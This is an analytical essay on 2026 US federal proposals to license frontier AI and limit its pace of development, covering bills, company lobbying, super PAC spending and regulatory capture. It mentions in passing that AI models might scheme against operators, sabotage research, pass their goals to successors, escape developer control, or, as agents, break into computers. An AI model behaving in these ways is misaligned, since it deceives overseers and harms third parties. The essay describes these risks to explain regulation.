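In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society, two other groups, Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with the Act's stronger measures, up to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check what companies declare about their models, including the compute used and test results. A formal investigation would let the Commission begin that checking and would probably give a court its first chance to rule on the exemption.

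## Licensing and limits on the pace of AI development in federal drafts

Congress could avoid the dispute in Brussels over unreleased models by writing a law that plainly covers them. In the first week of December 2026, members published two proposals. One would have government staff test a model before its developer used it, even internally, and would let officials limit how quickly models improve. The other would require a licence before release.

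American drug companies have needed federal clearance to sell new medicines since 1938, and nuclear power stations have needed licences since the 1950s. But American law rarely limits how fast a company may improve its product. The closest precedents are moratoriums, such as the federal government's 2014 pause in funding for experiments that might make influenza and SARS viruses more dangerous.

The case for limiting the pace of AI development draws on an idea from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines could build a still better one and set off an "intelligence explosion". AI safety researchers call this recursive self-improvement and worry that it could produce very capable systems faster than anyone could test them, with fewer people involved at each step.

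### The model bill of 2024

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license AI above some level of capability and could revoke licences. That September the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, published a one-page framework in which an independent body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models, including OpenAI. Anderljung and colleagues had also discussed licences in July, but Altman's testimony is the likelier source because the senators heard it in person.

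The Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, turned the idea into a complete bill in April 2024, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. Thomas Larsen, a former alignment researcher, had founded the group the year before. The bill sorted AI systems into four tiers, from low to extremely high concern, by how likely they were to have abilities that threatened public safety. Training compute was the starting test. Developers would have needed a permit from a new agency in the Commerce Department to train or release a high-concern system. Narrow products such as self-driving software could have received a quick exemption. The agency would also have tracked sales of advanced AI chips and could have halted dangerous work in an emergency.

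No member of Congress introduced the bill. The group had no legislator committed to its text, whereas Wiener had announced months before SB 1047 appeared that he wanted to regulate frontier models. A sponsor would also have had to defend a new agency, control over training, chip tracking and emergency powers at once. In May 2024 a Senate group led by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, instead recommended $32 billion a year for AI research and left most new rules to the committees.

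Several of the model bill's main features reappear in the federal drafts of 2026, including approval before release, emergency halts and a regulator in the Commerce Department. The new drafters may have read the model bill, but they could also have taken all three features from drug and nuclear power regulation, so the resemblance doesn't establish that the bill influenced them.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

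By 2025 the White House was hostile to this kind of proposal. According to CSIS, the Trump administration's AI policy centred on winning a race with China and removing regulation it considered burdensome. Hawley and Blumenthal still introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025.

Their bill would require the Department of Energy to test models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The department's laboratories already do classified work on nuclear weapons. Developers would have to take part and hand over what the department asked for, including code and model weights. A company that released a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

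The bill requires developers to take part in testing but sets no standard their models must meet, so it does not create a licensing system. The Center for AI Policy's proposal would have required developers to satisfy an official before training began, while Hawley and Blumenthal would gather evidence first and decide on permanent rules later. The department would have about a year to recommend those rules to Congress. It would also have to prepare options for managing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and the bill lists nationalisation as one option.

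The bill's vocabulary is the best clue to its sources. Its list of dangers to test for includes loss of control and "scheming", the term that Apollo Research and other evaluators use for a model deceiving its operators to pursue its own goals. Few people outside AI safety research used the word that way in 2025. The senators' staff had probably read the research or talked to someone who knew it, but no one has shown a link to a particular person or group.

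In September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Their bill was competing with dozens of other AI bills in the two chambers, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. The same week Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on Hawley's bill, Kennedy's bill, or Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence.

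### A letter from inside the companies

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing the frontier here means controlling when AI above a given level of capability is created. The signatories left open whether anyone should use these tools yet, which may be why so many people with different views could sign.

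One bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, has a documented link to the letter. Representatives George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced it in August. In its announcement, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Whitesides' office said the bill "responds directly to Pacing the Frontier". By then the letter had more than 1,300 signers, including chief executives and chief scientists.

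The bill is much more modest than its title suggests. It would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can do AI research on their own. Evaluators could ask companies that have testing agreements with the government for internal figures on how much development work their models do, including estimates of how much of that work no person reviewed. Federal tests before release would also have to cover a model's ability to do AI research.

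Nothing in the bill would slow a company down, and it deals only with American companies, although the letter had asked for an international effort. But any limit on automated research would need figures like these to work, and Whitesides was right that the federal government didn't have them.

### Four ways to slow down

On 5 August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group known for the forecast *AI 2027*, proposed limits on the pace of AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call the proposals in *How to pace the US frontier* tentative and say they spent "the better part of a week" on them. Larsen, one of the five authors, had founded the Center for AI Policy, the group behind the 2024 model bill.

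The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for customers. The group regards the pause as a stopgap.

Another option is to set minimum shares of computing power for particular uses. A company might have to use 70 per cent of its computing power to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research, which would leave 5 per cent for building better models. The company could still serve its customers and earn money. It could cheat by labelling ordinary research as safety research. Lifland and colleagues address this by making the company publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so that auditors needn't decide what counts as safety. A company is unlikely to publish its best new training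 method where rivals can read it. As algorithms improve, though, the company will be able to achieve more with the remaining 5 per cent, so the group wants the government to measure capabilities and adjust the shares.

The option closest to later proposals would let a company automate AI research only with models that had finished training some months earlier. The group's best guess is nine months. The delay would slow any cycle of self-improvement and postpone the time when a model is capable enough to sabotage the research or give its successor its own goals.

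The last option, which the group considers ideal if done well, is a ceiling on risk itself. Outside assessors would estimate how much danger each company was creating, and the government might require less than a 1 per cent existential risk per month. This would reward a company for choosing a less efficient but safer method. The example is alarming when annualised, however. A steady risk of 1 per cent a month comes to about 11 per cent a year:

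1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 0.11

If five companies each took the full risk they were allowed, and the risks were independent, the combined risk would be about 45 per cent a year, which no legislature would knowingly vote for. A much lower ceiling would be easier to defend, but it would be even harder to measure whether a company was under it.

### Amodei's two essays

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* in the early autumn. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), dated November, summarises its plan. Under the plan, companies would admit embedded evaluators with access like an employee's, democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, which led to its arrangement with METR.

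Between the two essays, Politico published the draft bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would have let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). SB 53 uses those figures to decide what a company must plan for and report, while the draft would have used them to limit when the government could intervene. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. Within days the company promised to revise it, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

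Amodei's second essay goes beyond setting a high bar for blocking a release. It outlines a law that would require developers to assess their models' risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also control the pace of frontier development and set "speed limits" to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei proposed a speed limit of 60 to 90 days for the law, and Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself. Amodei still rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable.

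These numbers are easier to compare with the AI Futures figure if each is treated as the delay before a finished model can be used to help with AI research. If a company finishes a better model every three months, a nine-month rule always keeps its researchers three generations behind, and a 90-day rule keeps them about one generation behind. With a 60-day delay, they have the newest model for about a third of the time, and with a 14-day delay, for about 85 per cent of it.

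The wait also puts a minimum on how long a chain of self-improvement can take. If ten models in a row each have to wait before working on the next, the waiting alone adds up as follows:

| Waiting period | Minimum delay over ten generations |
|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's own rule) | About 4.6 months |
| 60 to 90 days (Amodei's proposal for the law) | About 1.6 to 2.5 years |
| Nine months (AI Futures) | 7.5 years |

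Two weeks is long enough to run a set of safety tests, but it would hardly slow a company down. Anthropic's choice of such a short period is understandable, since a longer one would make it fall behind every rival without such a rule. Kaplan described the same problem when the company dropped its promise to pause, and it is the best argument for putting the longer period in a statute.

### The SAFE AI Act

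On 19 November Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-California), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Don Beyer (D-Virginia) released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act. They released the text of a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any internal or external deployment. Unlike METR's staff at Anthropic, these evaluators would not need a company's invitation. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) ranks the draft above its two main rivals.

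The clause on pace is the most unusual part of the draft. CAISI could require a developer to specify and then "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". It could also require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues believe CAISI could use this oversight requirement to ban fully automated AI research.

The word "specify" leaves unclear whether CAISI could reject a bound that was too loose. If CAISI could only require the developer to write a bound of its own, the clause would resemble SB 53, in which companies choose the promises the state will enforce. Under the draft's other provisions, the government sets the safety standards, which suggests that CAISI is meant to have this power, but the clause is important enough that it should say so explicitly.

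| Proposal | What it would limit | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act (August) | Nothing; CAISI would measure automated research | No limit |
| AI Futures, computing shares (August) | Computing power left for better models | About 5 per cent of the total |
| AI Futures, older models (August) | Models that may automate AI research | Nine months after training |
| Amodei (November) | Speed of self-improvement | 60 to 90 days in law; 14 days at Anthropic |
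| SAFE AI Act draft (December) | Growth in capabilities, or inputs; automation without oversight | Bounds specified when CAISI requires them |

Only the link between the letter and the Monitoring Act is documented, although the order of dates in the table suggests that an idea passed from a letter to a blog post to a bill. A limit on inputs resembles the AI Futures computing shares, and required human oversight has the same aim as the AI Futures rule about older models. But anyone trying to slow AI development would soon think of limiting its inputs or its outputs. Yudkowsky had proposed a ceiling on training compute in 2023, and the clause doesn't repeat the wording of any of these proposals.

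Amodei's second essay is an even less certain source. It is dated only by month, so it may have appeared after the outline of 19 November. Even if it came first, the sponsors had probably settled most of the full draft by the time of the outline, since the draft appeared less than two weeks later.

In Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Beyer said that the three sponsors were "continuing to seek input" from "experts and safety leaders". His statement documents contact with people in AI safety but does not name them. By the grades used for the other provisions, the pacing clause is therefore an earlier idea with no link shown, although some link is likely.

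### Halting orders, liability and the long wait

The SAFE draft would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as it became law. Jacobs describes this as a targeted power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". On this description, an order could come before anyone was hurt. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Secretary of Homeland Security a similar power, but only after an incident had occurred.

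The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Hugging Face, for example, could use such a rule. Hawley had taken a more conventional approach in the AI LEAD Act, which he introduced with Senator Dick Durbin in 2025. That bill would treat AI systems as products and make developers pay for harm caused by their failure to take reasonable care. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) attacked it as a setback for American AI and the economy.

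It is difficult for a victim to prove carelessness when the developer holds all the records and nobody has established what careful testing looks like. Under a rule based on what the model did, the victim wouldn't have to prove it. But a careful developer would have to pay for accidents it couldn't have foreseen, and small companies would find that hardest to insure against. Supporters of the rule can reply that somebody has to bear the cost, and that the developer is better placed to prevent the accident than a stranger whose computers its agents broke into.

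Most of the draft's other measures would begin 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed it in March 2027, evaluators and standards would not be in place until September 2028. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. Some delay is unavoidable because CAISI would need time to hire evaluators and write standards, but some of the pacing limits could start sooner. Lifland and colleagues think the government could already require companies to slow down with almost no preparation, and a waiting period written into the statute would need little more than a record of when each model finished training. Congress could apply a waiting period from the first month and let CAISI replace it later.

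### Schiff's licence

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It comes closest to the permit in the Center for AI Policy's bill, since a developer of an advanced model would need approval before releasing it. Private verification organisations would carry out the assessments, as under the FRONTIER Act, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee those organisations.

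Hashim and colleagues write that the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, it is less radical than the word "licensing" suggests. A company that now negotiates informally with officials could cite a statute if they delayed its model or treated a competitor better.

Requiring a licence to release a model mainly addresses what customers might do with it. It does much less to limit recursive self-improvement, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one for as long as it likes. The model bill of 2024 addressed this by requiring a permit before training, and the SAFE draft does so by requiring tests before internal use. Delaying a release reduces a company's revenue, which would slow it somewhat, but this controls internal research only indirectly.

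Neither proposal would override stronger state laws. Representative Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would not either, though the original version would have. Obernolte, who led the original with her, had not formally joined the new version. Of the three, only SAFE had sponsors from both parties.

The timing suggests that the sponsors were preparing for the next Congress. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, and this one ends in early January 2027, so Schiff will have to introduce MONITOR again. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described Democrats in October proposing rival plans in the hope of winning both chambers, and fearing that Republicans would rush through their own bill first. Democrats will control Congress from January, but they will still need President Trump's signature or enough Republicans to override a veto, and Maloy is at most the first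 of those Republicans.

### Would China win?

Opponents of any limit argue that American companies would slow down while Chinese ones carried on. Amodei rejects a pause partly for this reason.

Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese developers train their models partly on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation, and may also steal weights and methods. Less advanced American models would give them less to copy.

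The reply is right about the direction of the effect, but the outcome depends on its size. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and a law halves their speed. If Chinese companies keep going at full speed, they catch up in 12 months. If losing American models to copy slows them by a quarter, they take 24 months. The lead shrinks in both cases, and it would last only if Chinese progress slowed as much as American progress. A domestic limit therefore gains time, but an agreement needs to follow it.

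Everyone who proposed pacing in 2026 seems to have accepted some version of this. The July letter called for an international effort. The AI Futures Project's earlier plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, put international coordination before serious domestic rules, but the group now thinks that starting at home may be more realistic. Amodei wants export controls to protect the American lead while the US and China talk. In September the White House arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but this is far from an agreement on how fast to develop AI.

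### Can anyone measure the pace?

To enforce a limit on "the rate of growth in capabilities", CAISI would need a scale on which a given increase meant roughly the same thing each year. Lifland and colleagues suggest a combined measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges a model's results on many tests, plus some private tests that companies can't train for. An index can show that one model is better than another, but not whether a ten-point rise makes a model twice as dangerous or hardly more dangerous.

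The problem extends beyond proposals to slow AI development. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework and found that its most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, "rely on methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist". It concluded that the blueprint's duties, which look like a list, form a sequence whose early steps nobody had written down. The SAFE draft's 18 months could be defended as time for those steps, if CAISI gets the money and staff to carry them out.

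A limit on inputs doesn't require a measurement scale, because an auditor can count chips and hours. But better methods can get much more out of the same computing power, as Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models showed. A strict cap on training compute could therefore become generous within a year.

Waiting periods require the least from a regulator, but they have problems too. A company that updates a model every week might claim that it is still the old one. Someone also has to define what counts as automating AI research. Asking a model to fix a line of code probably doesn't count, while having a thousand agents design and run experiments overnight clearly does. In discussing their risk ceiling, Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that auditors would have to be able to tell such uses apart. Whitesides and Harrigan's bill would at least start the collection of the information needed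 to do so.

### Who controls the regulator

An official who can halt a model can also threaten to do so to win favours from its developer or to punish a company that criticises the government. A single government that controlled which AI systems existed and who could use them would have great power over everyone else. People who worry about AI concentrating power therefore have reason to dislike both an unregulated race to develop AI and a regulator that can veto models.

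The AI Futures Project concedes that its favourite option, a risk ceiling, is less robust to "government malice and/or incompetence" than the simpler rules, because estimates of existential risk are subjective. An assessor under pressure could estimate the risk at 0.5 per cent for a friendly company and 2 per cent for a hostile one. A court could not easily say that either figure was wrong, whereas it could check whether nine months had passed.

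The SAFE sponsors promise due process, and Jacobs stresses that the emergency power is targeted. But the draft allows a release to be blocked if a model seems unacceptably dangerous. That standard is so broad that developers have less protection than those assurances suggest, unless they can get a quick hearing before someone other than the Secretary. A fixed waiting period and a published test would make favouritism harder, but would sometimes delay a harmless model.

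The danger of abuse would remain even without a new law. In June the Commerce Department used export rules that Congress wrote for other purposes to impose restrictions that led Anthropic to suspend two of its models for all customers.

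## Funders, fellowships and company lobbying

The officials who would use these powers rely on advisers, and outside groups pay some of those advisers. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had given heavily to AI safety, was funding AI staff across Washington. Critics saw this as a sign that money and well-placed people, more than good arguments, had drawn the government's attention to catastrophic risk.

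### Fellows in Congress and the agencies

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The Chronicle of Philanthropy says Horizon trains people with technical expertise and helps them find one- or two-year posts in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments and think tanks. Open Philanthropy gave Horizon $2.9 million to get started, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Lazzaro (2023), summarising Politico's report for *Fortune*, reported more than a dozen AI fellows.

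The foundation also had ties to the companies that Congress was considering regulating. It was an early backer of OpenAI, and Holden Karnofsky, one of the foundation's leaders, is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic. Deborah Raji, who had studied how outsiders could audit AI, suspected that a licensing system would suit these companies. "There will only be a subset of companies positioned to accommodate a licensing regime," she said, as quoted in The New American, a conservative magazine.

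Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation. He said its founders had worked as consultants to the foundation when they started the fellowship, but only until they could set up a legal entity and pay the fellows themselves. He denied that the foundation had a say in choosing, training or placing fellows. Horizon justifies the programme by saying that lawmakers had been slow to understand social media and the gig economy, and needed people who knew the next technology better.

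Levine's answer addresses control, but a funder doesn't need to pick the fellows if the programme mostly attracts people who already share the funder's worries. But anyone recruiting AI experts in 2022 would have found many who worried about catastrophic risk, whoever funded the programme.

No published account ties a Horizon fellow to a specific clause in any of these laws or bills. That is fairly weak evidence that no fellow wrote any of the text, since congressional staff rarely say who wrote what. A fellow might have put the word "scheming" into Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, for example, but so might a staffer who had read Apollo Research's papers. Fellows are even less likely to have shaped the state laws, because Horizon placed them in Washington, and legislators in Sacramento, Albany and Springfield passed the first statutes on frontier models.

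The closest thing to a documented case involves the RAND Corporation, a think tank. In December 2023 Politico reported that people at RAND had helped draft President Biden's executive order, including its reporting requirements for powerful models. Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year. If the report is right, it provides some of the missing evidence connecting AI safety to the order, although no published account names anyone at RAND as the author of the 10^26 threshold.

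That December, Politico also reported that Google, Microsoft and others were helping to pay for AI fellows in Congress through a programme run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Nobody has linked those fellows to a specific clause in a bill either.

Money and argument are also harder to separate than critics suggest. Open Philanthropy has been a major funder of the Centre for the Governance of AI, whose researchers wrote much of the work on compute thresholds, and of the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm sponsored SB 1047. Without that money, fewer people would have had the time to write the papers or draft the bill. But they still had to persuade legislators, who rejected much of what the grantees wanted.

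### What each side spent

The known sums measure different things, so nobody should add them up.

| Who | Amount | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $2.9 million | Start-up grant to Horizon | Press report |
| Meta | About $24 million | Federal lobbying on all subjects, 2024 | Filings |
| OpenAI | About $1.8 million | Federal lobbying on all subjects, 2024 | Filings |
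| Anthropic | About $0.7 million | Federal lobbying on all subjects, 2024 | Filings |
| Leading the Future | $80.8 million | Raised by its super PACs for the 2026 elections | Tracker based on filings |
| Public First Action | $80 million | Raised by the end of June 2026 | The group's own statement |
| Meta | $65 million | Held by two political committees | Tracker |

During California's debate over SB 1047, the companies that opposed the bill had far more to spend on politics than its sponsors did. Wealthy investors also had personal connections. Astral Codex Ten cites Ron Conway, who helped organise technology companies against the 2021 campaign to recall Governor Newsom and gave $200,000 to defeat the recall. Conway later lobbied against SB 1047, though no evidence shows that his lobbying decided Newsom's veto.

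By 2026 the safety side had much more money than before, largely because Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, supported it. Two networks of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, fought over AI regulation. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million early in 2026 to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind that network, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

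Both networks' finances are partly hidden. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. Citation Needed's tracker showed only $80.8 million in the accounts of Leading the Future's super PACs as late as the autumn. Some of the difference may come from pledges and from Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to disclose its donors. On the other side, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* found $30 million from undisclosed sources in Public First Action's accounts.

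Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending the company's gift on elections. This restricts the group less than it appears to, because the group can spend Anthropic's money on other work and other donors' money on campaigns. Dario Amodei also personally gave $1 million to the network.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

The two networks spent the most on the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in June. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. (Sledge, working from federal filings, puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million.)

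Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who also supports regulation and had campaigned on AI safety. The side that wanted more regulation lost despite spending nearly twice as much as the side that had targeted Bores.

The race might still have frightened other legislators. A threat like this works by making politicians cautious, which election results can't measure. Leading the Future had named Bores as its first target in November 2025, a month before Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on condition that the legislature weaken it. No evidence connects the two events, and Hochul had other reasons to want a law that matched California's.

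AI groups mostly avoided close contests in the general election. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Stan reports that Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive race was $4.8 million for the Republican Darline Graham, who lost South Carolina's Senate election. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) points out that groups that put most of their money into safe seats can claim a high success rate without having changed a result. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

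Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released their outline of the SAFE AI Act, the strictest federal draft so far, sixteen days after the election. That timing would have been unlikely if campaign money had been deciding what Congress was willing to consider. The break-ins by AI agents that summer probably did more than either network to make such a bill possible.

### Anthropic's draft bill

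A company can also influence a law by writing it. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft is the clearest example in this history of a company putting its own proposals into statutory language, although Anthropic had won changes to SB 1047 by letter two years earlier. OpenAI had published a blueprint for federal law in June, but as a policy paper rather than a bill. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that the blueprint appeared in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders.

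Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The harm also had to reach SB 53's threshold of 50 people harmed or $1 billion in damage, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Stanciuc reports that the Commerce Department would have had to ask a federal court to block a model, and that the draft barred any other agency or official from suspending one.

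The judge would have decided every question "without deference" to the department or to the outside evaluators who had examined the model. Hashim adds that the judge would have had to consider how an order would hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of Encode, pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

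SB 53 uses those figures only for planning and reporting, and a company loses little if it plans for a disaster that never happens. The draft would have required officials to prove in advance that a disaster of that size was coming.

Another change in the wording may matter more than the figures. SB 53 covers a "foreseeable and material" risk, while the draft required an imminent one. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance over the next year of helping someone start a pandemic that kills a million people. The expected toll is 20,000 deaths:

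0.02 × 1,000,000 = 20,000

SB 53 would clearly require the developer to plan for this risk. Under the draft, a judge could reasonably have found that a small chance of harm spread over a year was not imminent, and left the model on sale. Most of the worst dangers that AI safety researchers describe are similarly uncertain and hard to date.

The FRONTIER Act also reserves its emergency orders for imminent danger, but it lets the Secretary of Commerce issue them. It requires verifiers to hold a licence, whereas evaluators under Anthropic's draft would have registered with the Commerce Department and certified their own competence. The department could never have set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that these evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

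The draft would also have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In June, Anthropic had told Congress not to block state regulation without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk, according to *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026). Critics thought the company was now offering to give up the state laws for a federal one that was not rigorous. The draft would also have barred state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought it would make dangerous models harder to stop.

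### The company's defence

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, published a long reply, which Mowshowitz quotes. He wrote that congressional offices had wanted to see what the company's policy framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, including Amodei's ideas on pacing, which were too new. He conceded that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds, which came straight from California law, and promised to rewrite the language on state laws.

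Cimino argued that the power to block a model is substantial and that a government could abuse it. Anthropic had good reason to think so, because it was fighting the Pentagon in court over a decision to blacklist it as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. In June, the Commerce Department's export restrictions had also led it to take two models offline. Cimino said that export controls and the government's other national security powers would remain in place, so the draft would not have protected the company from similar restrictions.

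He compared the court procedure to the one for urgent dangers at work. Mowshowitz replied that workplace accidents, however terrible, are ordinary in scale, while a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. He wanted officials to be able to take a model down first, with a quick court challenge afterwards. He had a point about speed. The company's worry about abuse is a reason to give developers a prompt hearing after an order, but it doesn't justify making the government win a lawsuit before it can act in an emergency. The Kill Switch Act, for example, combines an immediate order with a right of appeal.

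Hashim called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act but found some improvements in it, including good provisions on companies' security and coverage of automated AI research and models that escape containment. AI safety researchers had raised these dangers early, and Anthropic, which employed many such researchers, was well placed to write about them. The provisions that gave others power over Anthropic were weak.

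Amodei said on 7 December that he had not read the text, that some congressional offices had asked for it, and that his team had gone too far by turning concepts into a complete document, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). His account supports Cimino's claim about where the request came from. Still, it is odd that the head of a company that considers AI policy vital had not read the law it was proposing.

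### Do safety rules serve large companies?

Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry turns the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. Opponents of SB 1047 said large AI companies were using fear of catastrophe to burden smaller rivals. The companies' positions on each measure are a way to test this claim.

| Measure | Companies in favour or willing to accept it | Companies and groups against it |
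|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments; Elon Musk, the head of xAI | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz |
| SB 53 | Anthropic; Meta called it a positive step once signed | The California Chamber of Commerce and technology trade groups; OpenAI asked for an exemption for companies that followed federal or European rules |
| RAISE Act | OpenAI and Anthropic, once Hochul had signed it | Leading the Future, which campaigned against its co-author |
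| EU Code of Practice | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed; xAI signed one chapter | Meta |

The charge that AI safety bills were meant to hurt startups fits SB 1047 poorly. It was the strictest bill, and three of the largest developers fought it. Astral Codex Ten argues that this proved those making the charge "exactly wrong". That goes a little too far, because Altman had asked the Senate for a federal licensing agency the year before OpenAI opposed California's milder bill, and a company can dislike one regulator while hoping for another that it expects to influence. But the bill's cost threshold would have exempted nearly every startup, which is hard to explain if the purpose was to hurt them.

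The revenue tests in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act exempt small companies even more clearly. Raji's argument about licensing is stronger against rules that require permission before training or release, such as the Center for AI Policy's model bill or Schiff's MONITOR Act. An established company could keep a large legal team to handle applications, while a newcomer might run out of money waiting for approval. David Sacks made a similar complaint about the 10^25 threshold in Anthropic's draft.

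In a second kind of capture, companies weaken a law until it requires little more than they already do. The record fits this kind much better. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". The late cuts to the bill's fines, whistleblower protection and incident reports also fit this pattern.

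A law that matches existing practice has some value because it stops a company from quietly abandoning the practice and makes careless rivals catch up. AI safety groups accepted SB 53 partly for those reasons. But such a law can't give an outsider the power to refuse, which many of them had wanted from the start. Anthropic has gone further than its competitors in asking for rules and has let METR's evaluators work inside the company, but its draft bill let the government refuse only after a judge agreed.
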